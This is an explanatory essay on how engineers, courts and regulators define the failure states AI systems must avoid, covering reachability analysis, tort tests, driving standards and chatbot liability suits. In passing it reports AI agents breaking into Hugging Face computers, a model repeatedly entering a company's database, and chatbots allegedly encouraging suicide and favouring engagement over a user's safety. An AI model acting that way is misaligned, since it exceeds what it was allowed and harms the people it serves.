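# Who Specifies the Failure States an AI System Must Avoid, and by What Standard

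## Failure states, and the three legal tests that define them

A failure state is a condition of the world that a system must never bring about. It may be a collision for a car, or an emptied bank account for a shopping assistant. Every safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) assumes a list of such states, and somebody has to write it. The list often seems obvious. But in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out plans on their own, broke into computers at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. It is less obvious whether the system has failed in such a case, and who decides.

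Under American tort law, the law by which injured people sue for compensation, the answer may well be no. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) considers a close parallel. A model malfunctions and keeps entering a company's online database. It does no tangible damage, but the company spends heavily to investigate and protect itself. If the law treated the model as an agent capable of breaking it, the intrusion could conceivably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal statute against hacking. But tort law offers the company nothing. To compensate it, a court would have to borrow the substance of that Act and create a new duty for the developer. An engineer who had written "no access to other people's systems" into the specification would immediately call the same event a failure.

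### The failure set in control engineering

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft, cars and robots, have the most exact vocabulary for failure states. The failure set contains all of them, and the specifier is whoever decides what belongs in it. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) calls writing the set down "the first step in any safety framework" and separates it from the system's goals. People's values go into the objective, where the system may trade one against another, while their critical needs become constraints that must always hold. These needs can be financial, social or psychological as well as physical.

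The mathematics starts from a margin function, l(x), which gives every state x a number. The number is negative exactly when x lies inside the failure set, and engineers usually choose it to measure the distance to the set's edge. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, set out the steps that follow. A domain expert chooses the failure set F. A method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then takes F, together with a model of how the system moves, and computes a value function V(x). This is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from x if it does its utmost, from now on, to keep away from failure. V satisfies the equation

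V(x) = min { l(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) },

where f(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a. So the value of a state is its own margin or the best value within reach at the next step, whichever is lower. The unsafe set U contains every state where V(x) is below zero. A system in such a state is doomed to fail despite its best efforts, as Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put it, and this can be so while nothing has yet gone wrong.

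Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate the point with a car closing on stopped traffic, but the arithmetic is shorter with a wall. In this example, a car that cannot swerve drives at a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Failure means being less than half a metre from the wall, so l = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. Braking to a standstill takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres, so V = d − 0.5 − 25. At 30 metres, V is 4.5, and the car can stop with that much to spare. At 20 metres, the margin l is still 19.5, but V is −5.5. The car is five metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so it will hit the wall.

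The unsafe set depends on who specifies the failure set. Someone who knows that people work beside the wall demands a gap of 10 metres, which puts the car at 30 metres, previously safe, in the unsafe set, since 30 − 10 − 25 = −5. An insurer who counts only impacts above 10 metres per second as failures classifies the car at 20 metres as safe, because full braking slows it to about 9 metres per second by the time it hits the wall. The car, the brakes and the equation are the same in all three versions. The calculation finds the unsafe set for any failure set it is given, but no step in it checks whether that failure set was a good choice.

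Engineers also have to supply other inputs, some of which are judgments. When people are involved, Bajcsy and Fisac compute the unsafe set against the worst behaviour that the designer has decided to allow for, so a more pessimistic designer gets a larger unsafe set. The model of motion can also be wrong. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that entered a slippery patch and went 1.5 times as fast as its learned model predicted. Existing safety filters, which are programs that override an action when V falls too low, reacted too weakly, and the car crashed. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter calibrated to rarely let a failure through will also refuse safe actions.

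### Failure sets learned from examples

Unlike distance to a wall, a spill is hard to write as a formula, and so is much of what people want from AI systems. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe and used its output as the margin function. They used this to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles, including when a person was steering the arm by remote control.

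When a system learns failure states from labelled data, someone still has to specify what the labels mean. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) chose the thresholds. They counted wax in a pan as overheated when its average temperature passed 72°C, and rice as spilled when more than five grains had visibly left the bottle. A system may also be unable to detect the failure that its specifier has in mind. In their experiment, a filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan of wax in time in 85% of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it in time in every trial.

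Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that the failure set for AI agents that work in text should consist of outcomes in the world rather than forbidden words. If a shopping agent must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, the failure set contains every balance below that line. In their simulated shop, the margin function was the $50 budget minus the cart total, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. An unaided Llama model removed items without accounting for the large ones left in the cart, which would break the budget. The guardrail that Pandya and colleagues trained on outcomes met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. They acknowledge as a limitation that each guardrail serves one fixed specification, whereas different stakeholders need different ones.

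Bajcsy and Fisac suggest several sources for these specifications. An AI system could learn some individual needs from a user's explicit feedback (a severe allergy, for instance) and infer others from the user's behaviour. It could also draw on common sense about what harms people. For universal needs, societal stakeholders would decide on "factory rules" and designers would encode them. Bajcsy and Fisac leave open who these stakeholders are and how they should decide. Courts have long settled similar questions by other means.

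### Three legal tests

The foreseeability test belongs to negligence, the branch of tort law that deals with carelessness. A harm is foreseeable if someone in the defendant's position could have anticipated a harm of that kind. The test is objective, so a document that the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). However, plaintiffs can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of foreseeability, according to *Operational Agency* (2026).

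The reasonable-person test also comes from negligence law. It compares the defendant's conduct with that of a careful person in the same circumstances and requires care that is neither extraordinary nor minimal, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed the same three factors as an inequality in 1947.

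The risk-utility test comes from product liability, the law of defective goods. A design fails the test if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given that a safer design was available. Courts have not settled whether the test applies to AI models. Some have begun to treat AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, but Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

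None of these tests yields a failure set directly. An engineer's failure set consists of states of the world, so a car that has hit the wall has failed however carefully anyone built or drove it. Negligence depends on conduct and product liability on design, so a developer that took care may owe nothing even when its model does harm. Both also require an injury of a kind the law recognises, so carelessness that harms no one creates no liability. The closest equivalent to a failure set in tort law is the range of injuries it recognises, which has large gaps. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, then on Ramakrishnan's account the customer has no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by drawing on criminal law and the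 law of intentional wrongs, and would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be unlawful for a person.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, is also working on liability for AI harm. In October 2024 its council approved *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to derive principles for courts, regulators and technologists from existing tort doctrine. Its advisers were due to discuss a draft in June 2026.

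### Rules and standards

All three tests are standards rather than rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. The requirement that a grocery store clean up a spill within a reasonable time is a standard, because nobody knows exactly how long that is until a court has considered the store, the spill and the hour of the day. A law that gave every store three minutes would be a rule. The distinction doesn't depend on the level of detail, since a rule can be crude or intricate.

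Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards largely as one of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging what they did. In the simplest version, a rule costs R to write and r per use, while a standard costs S and s, with R larger than S and s larger than r. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can work out its requirements at low cost than with a standard whose content is determined later.

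Developers have to interpret a legal command to avoid catastrophes every time they train, test or release a model. This frequent use favors a rule over a standard, even though catastrophes are rare and unlike one another and courts would seldom apply the command. But a rule is hard to write, partly because its drafters have to find out about failures that have never happened. If they know too little, the rule will cover too much or too little. For example, a rule that counts deaths leaves out every break-in that kills nobody.

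A human driver can set off with only the instruction to be careful and work out what that requires along the way. A safety filter cannot compute anything until l(x) has a value for every state, so someone must first turn the standard into a failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user do this while the robot is running, by showing it an image of the state to avoid. A calibrated threshold determines how similar another state must be to count as failure. Even then, the failure set must be specified before the robot can act to avoid it. A judge, by contrast, has to decide only about what happened, and knows how it turned out.

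### Who writes the list

Ramakrishnan describes developers as having far more expertise than nearly everyone else, including regulators, courts, potential plaintiffs and even academic specialists. Former employees of the leading companies founded many of the independent groups that test models, and those groups depend on the companies' cooperation for access. Developers want to build and release powerful models, and they are racing each other to do it. They are accountable to investors and customers and, under negligence law, to the people they injure. But a developer that investigates and discloses its risks may be supplying evidence against itself in a negligence case. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and one that already expects ruin may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

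A court, by contrast, learns about one dispute, mostly from the evidence and experts that the parties bring. Its job is to resolve that dispute in line with earlier decisions, subject to review by higher courts and to limits on how far judges may legitimately make new law. It can't rule until someone sues, and plaintiffs may struggle to find a competent expert willing to testify against a leading AI company. Ramakrishnan proposes to ease this difficulty by letting a case go to the jury once the plaintiff has shown that the model clearly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness.

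Legislatures can do things that judges cannot, such as imposing penalties for failing to disclose an incident, or making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company employed no independent investigators. Legislators answer to voters and want laws that voters will recognise as a response to a problem, which may be why the liability statutes and bills Ramakrishnan surveys deal mostly with harms already alleged in court, such as suicides allegedly encouraged by chatbots. Legislators' knowledge is general, and much of it comes from hearings and interested parties.

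Regulators work within the mandate the legislature gives them, and they answer to the legislature and to the courts that review their decisions. They want rules they can enforce and no disasters while they are in charge. They are the only public body of the four that can routinely examine a system before it has hurt anyone, but what they know depends on what the law entitles them to see. Ramakrishnan calls the existing advance regulation of these models anemic, and wants government officials or independent private firms to have the legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the models' risks before anyone is harmed.

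## Automated driving: the careful and competent driver as a measure

Road vehicle regulators have settled on a version of the reasonable-person test for automated driving, comparing the system with a careful and competent driver. Because they approve a system before it has hurt anyone, they have to describe that driver in enough detail to make the comparison on a test track or in a simulation.

### Reasonable, average and ideal

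The test goes back to an English case, Vaughan v Menlove (1837), which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells. A man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he answered that he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the neighbour's property burned. The man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have known better. The court made him pay anyway, because a reasonable person would have known and taken precautions.

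So a defendant's limited abilities are no excuse, and common practice is no excuse either, at least in principle. Rane gives the example of texting while driving, which the average person may occasionally do but the reasonable person does not.

Jurors have to decide how far above average the reasonable person stands, so the question is partly empirical. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia asked participants to estimate the average, ideal or reasonable amount of something in a range of legal settings. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the reasonable. In the other settings, the reasonable amount also fell between the average and the ideal.

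Yonathan Arbel put similar questions to language models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). He reran three published experiments, on negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of the human subjects, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the negligence experiment, the models' answers, like those of the human subjects, depended more on whether other people usually take a precaution than on whether its benefits exceed its costs. These results fit poorly with Judge Hand's inequality, which has no term for custom. They also suggest that a jury's idea of careful driving will change as common driving practices change.

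### The British standard

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a driver. To judge whether it is safe, the Secretary of State must consult a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

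The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport put it out for consultation on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September and the final text should go to Parliament in 2027.

The draft contains ten principles, including that a vehicle should obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively and behave predictably. The Act would have permitted a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the Department chose "equivalent". It reasoned that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that a British standard stricter than the international one would delay vehicles that are expected to save lives. When an earlier government proposed the same level, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while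 others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

The Department also declined to set a numerical target for collisions, mainly because too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to provide the data. Instead, it describes careful driving as a set of behaviours that an examiner can look for. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

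All of this remains a standard in Kaplow's sense. An engineer who reads that a vehicle should respond to hazards "proactively" doesn't know how far from a hazard it has to brake.

### A driver made of numbers

Courts have sometimes resisted turning reasonableness into a number. Rane describes a Nevada trial in which the judge told the jury that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision and called the concept inherently qualitative. That case concerned criminal proof rather than care. A safety test for a car, however, needs numbers, and one UN regulation provides them.

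UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. In the text published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), an annex separates preventable emergencies from unpreventable ones based on the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver. If the simulated driver would avoid the crash, the system must avoid it too.

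One of the emergencies is a cut-in, in which another vehicle suddenly merges in front. The annex gives two driver models. The simpler one can only brake, and it does so in fixed steps:

1. Vehicles normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane, so the driver perceives no risk until the other vehicle has drifted further than that.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in.
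3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

Suppose the automated car is closing on the other vehicle at 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second) and the other vehicle holds its speed. The gap shrinks by 5.56 × 1.15 = 6.4 metres before the simulated driver brakes, by another 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres under full braking until the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the drift becomes perceptible.

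If the other vehicle starts to drift 15 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the system has failed. If the drift starts 5 metres ahead, the simulated driver would also have crashed, so the annex classes the collision as unpreventable, even though the damage may be identical.

The main text of the regulation has a separate formula for cut-ins, which measures the gap later, once the intruding tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At this closing speed, the system must avoid the crash if more than about 4.5 metres remain and the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This formula gives the same results for the two examples. A vehicle that begins to drift at 15 metres and takes a second to reach that point is still 9.4 metres away, so the system must avoid the crash. A vehicle that begins to drift at 5 metres is only 1 metre away after 0.72 seconds, so the formula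 does not require the system to avoid it.

Control engineers would call the 10-metre line the edge of the human driver's unsafe set. A machine that reacts faster has a smaller unsafe set. In states that are inside the driver's set but outside its own, the machine could still prevent the collision, but the annex does not require it to. UNECE acknowledges that a system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

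### Changing the comparator

Most of the 10 metres comes from the driver's delay, so the line depends on which driver the regulator has in mind. At this closing speed, each tenth of a second of delay changes the distance by 0.56 metres. The table changes only the delay, not the brakes. The inattentive driver and the fast machine are illustrations and do not come from the regulation.

| Comparator | Delay before braking | Gap needed | Crash from 15 m | Crash from 5 m |
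|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who looks away for two seconds | 3.15 s | 21.1 m | Excused | Excused |
| Simulated driver in Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 10.0 m | Failure | Excused |
| Machine that reacts in a tenth of a second | 0.1 s | 4.1 m | Failure | Failure |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compares its system with a reference driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the road. This rules out the top row of the table. The Department for Transport thinks such an "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

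Waymo's best-known safety figures compare its fleet's crash rates with those of actual human drivers, rather than with a careful and competent driver. Research by Waymo, cited by the Department, found that its fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. But actual drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and the Department concludes only that the fleet does better than an average driver. The size of the reduction makes it plausible that Waymo's cars match a careful driver, but cannot establish it.

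It is also uncertain whether the UN's simulated driver is competent and careful. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both UN models on 38 real near-crash cut-ins taken from recordings of everyday driving. The simpler model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three of the cases. A system held to that model could have been excused for crashing in those three cases, even though the human drivers had avoided a collision. The alternative UN model, which anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, was overly careful. The sample was small and included only cut-ins, but these were the situations the models were written for.

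The newest international rules leave the choice of comparator more open. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A working paper on interpreting the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, without presuming that any one approach is better. If that guidance is adopted, the manufacturer will define the comparator and the approval authority will decide whether to accept it. This suits a technology that has to work on very different roads. But a difference of a few tenths of a second in the manufacturer's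 assumptions can determine whether a crash counts as a failure or an unpreventable accident, so the authority will need to check those assumptions as closely as it checks the car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

When a crash reaches an American court, the jury may never be asked whether the machine drove like a careful person. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and relying on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

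The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) listed the claims against Tesla as defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The design claim was a product liability claim about what Tesla had built, not how well Autopilot drove on the evening of the crash. Before the trial, the court held that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including the two-lane road where the crash happened. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this as a recurring theme in Autopilot deaths since 2016.

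In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

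The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on Tesla's side with three other business groups, is the most detailed public criticism of the verdict. The Chamber stresses that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so overrode the car's safety features. The plaintiffs had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the Chamber, none was customary in 2019, and no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused some cars to stop for phantom threats. Arbel's results suggest that jurors usually give such appeals to custom considerable weight, but this jury was not persuaded.

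A regulator using the UN annex must class a crash as either preventable or unpreventable, whereas the jury could divide the responsibility. The effect of that division depended on who was suing. Tesla had to pay because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers themselves. The same design and the same moment of inattention could have cost Tesla nothing in another case, so a verdict of this kind is poor guidance for an engineer who wants to know which states the car must avoid.

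### Better on average

Rane would extend the reasonable-person test from drivers to AI systems generally. Rane argues that AI systems are entering areas where human behaviour has set the norm, and that the law already has a way to judge that behaviour. Rane treats intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities and complains that researchers mostly measure the first. They count a model's errors, whereas a court would also ask whether a reasonable person might have made the same error, and whether the people nearby could have understood it and limited the damage. Just as the owner of the haystack in Vaughan v Menlove could not plead his own poor judgment, a developer that knows its model is erratic can't use that as an excuse.

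Rane raises some of the objections to this. Ideas of what is reasonable change over time and differ between places. A system built in the United States to spot poachers in African national parks may flag a farmer protecting his livestock. The UK draft deals with the same problem by requiring any comparison with human drivers to use drivers representative of Great Britain.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object to a different use of human drivers as a yardstick. The car industry commonly defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Many developers argue that a vehicle meets this definition if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians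 killed. If 100 people used to die each year, 20 of them on foot, then 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. Many people would find this result unacceptable despite the lower total.

Koopman and Widen's other examples are real. US regulators had one driving system recalled because its programming let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argue that the public would object to a machine that breaks traffic law by design, even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Most of the 74 involved no crash, so a comparison of crash rates would miss them. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from American motorways in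 November 2026 after a spate of incidents. A low crash rate across all roads had not shown whether the cars were safe enough on motorways.

The objection is strongest when the comparator is the average driver. A careful driver stops at stop signs and makes way for fire engines, so a regulator who tests behaviour one situation at a time would catch many of these problems. The UK draft also adds a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users. But tests of single manoeuvres will tend to miss patterns across thousands of journeys, such as a concentration of incidents in one neighbourhood.

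Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on overall risk. This is close to what a control engineer does when specifying a failure set. Koopman and Widen would take the constraints from "stakeholders" but, like Bajcsy and Fisac, do not settle who the stakeholders are.

### Tasks that no human performs

The UN could write its model because millions of people drive and researchers have measured how fast they react. Other tasks have no such record. Rane mentions Go and protein structure prediction, where AI systems succeeded by finding solutions that people would not ordinarily produce. Rane sees no need for the reasonable-person test while the systems stay within those uses, and wants it applied as soon as they come into contact with the public. But a system that comes into contact with the public may still have no human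 counterpart.

Even driving includes a task of this kind. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco, attributed to a nearby concert that had overloaded the mobile phone network. By stopping, each car may have done what a careful driver would do after losing their bearings. But nobody has driven a whole fleet at once, so no careful and competent driver's record can show how many cars may stop on the same street.

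A regulator could instead use the careful developer as the comparator, judging the system by what a responsible company would have done before releasing it. Courts already apply this test in negligence cases, and it makes sense for any task, but it does not produce a failure set. The regulator could also compare the system with the best existing machine, as in the bottom row of the table. That standard would rise with every new release, and the companies it is meant to bind would own most of the data needed to write it. The remaining option is to prohibit certain outcomes directly, without a comparator, for example by limiting how many robotaxis may block a street at one time. Someone would then have to choose the limit without a human driver's performance to base it on.

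## Chatbot injuries: weighing a design's risks against its usefulness

The risk-utility test compares a chatbot with a safer version of itself. A court has no careful and competent human to compare it with, because nobody holds private conversations with millions of people at once. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenage boys, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, have brought courts close to applying this test to chatbots, although neither has reached a verdict.

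### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his friends and family, and fell in love with a chatbot modelled on a character from Game of Thrones. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had worked closely with them.

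The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. Lawyers dispute whether such an app is a product because the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, which means that the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) adds that once a chatbot counts as a product, it is subject to a well-developed body of law, which some call highly punitive.

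The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in its *Order* of 21 May 2025, let most of the case proceed. Judge Anne Conway began with the older Restatement, which Florida follows and which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One court rejected a product liability claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in a case where a pedestrian alleged that the app had distracted the driver who hit him. It did so because his complaint concerned the app's design, not any idea the app conveyed.

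Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Some allegations were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent material, and had chatbots imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

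This distinction will be hard to maintain. A chatbot's failures take the form of words, and a lawyer can redraft almost any complaint about what a chatbot wrote as a complaint about the filter that should have stopped it. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a plaintiff could argue the same about nearly any harmful output. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is also unsettled. The defendants compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but did not explain why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so another judge could still decide that it is.

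Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as extending earlier decisions about social media design to chatbots. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical and warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove them. Garcia never had to, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before anyone had weighed the app's risks against its usefulness.

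### What makes a design defective

Courts use two rival tests for a defective design. Under the older one, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. This test works well when everyone knows how the product should behave. For example, jurors know without expert testimony that a bottle of lemonade should not explode.

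The risk-utility test appears in Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A design is defective under this section if two things are true:

1. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm.
2. Leaving that alternative out made the product "not reasonably safe".

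The comments to the section list factors a court may consider, including how likely and serious the harm is, what warnings came with the product, and how the alternative design would have affected the product's cost, its performance and consumers' range of choice. Consumer expectations are also a factor, but they do not settle the case alone.

The choice between the tests changes what a family has to prove. In Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and declined to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design. Garcia could therefore have won without describing a better chatbot. California allows both tests. Under its leading case, Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in Soule v. General Motors (1994),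 the state's Supreme Court confined the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. It thought they could not judge a car's behaviour in a complicated collision that way.

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025, at age 16. His parents sued in California that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The same article doubts that courts will classify a language model as a product.

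It is unclear what an ordinary customer expects of a chatbot. Most people would probably be shocked if one discussed methods of suicide with a child. But expectations fall as bad news spreads, and a company could lower them further by warning people that its product is unreliable. A test based on expectations would then excuse the chatbots with the worst reputations. The risk-utility test avoids this because it counts a danger even when customers know about it. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the family of another ChatGPT user, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, has pleaded both tests and named safer designs that they say OpenAI could have used.

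### The missing safeguard

The Raines propose an alternative design in which ChatGPT would have ended the conversation. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and detected how serious the situation was, but never cut him off. Their complaint attributes this to a design that put continued engagement ahead of his safety, according to Fortune (2025).

A plaintiff who proposes an alternative design has to show that it was feasible. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that OpenAI already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI could build the safeguard, but weaker evidence that the safeguard would have been worth having, because a request for song lyrics is easier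 to recognise than a suicidal intention, and mistakenly refusing a request for lyrics does less harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It replied in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to TechSpot, OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family answers that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer has since called the model "insufficiently aligned".

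The two accounts agree that ChatGPT had one safeguard, recommending help, and that it kept talking. So the question under Section 2(b) is whether a reasonable developer would have designed it to end the conversation as well. The ban in the terms of use does little to answer this, because writing it placed no burden on OpenAI, and by the family's account the system could detect that the ban was being broken and continued anyway. Enforcing the ban would have imposed some burden, and the risk-utility test requires a court to work out how much.

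### A million interruptions

Judge Hand's inequality, from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), is the usual way to set out the sum. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. On Hand's test, the owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) was less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the resulting loss (L):

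B < P × L.

Hand was judging conduct, whereas Section 2(b) applies to a design, but the comparison is nearly the same. B is mostly an attendant's wages in the case of a barge and mostly lost usefulness in the case of a chatbot.

Suppose that a developer could add a safeguard that ends any conversation in which a classifier detects talk of suicide. All the numbers here are invented. The safeguard would prevent six grave injuries a year, and it would interrupt a million harmless conversations, among them those of novelists, nursing students and people grieving for a friend. It costs $5 million a year to run, and the court values each grave injury at $10 million. The expected loss, P × L, is then 6 × $10 million = $60 million a year. If v is the value of one uninterrupted conversation, the burden in dollars is

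B = 5,000,000 + 1,000,000 × v.

The two sides are equal when v is $55. If the user's annoyance at an interruption is valued at $1, B is $6 million and the chatbot without the safeguard is defective. If it is valued at $100, B is $105 million and the same chatbot is reasonably safe, although the engineering and the injuries are unchanged.

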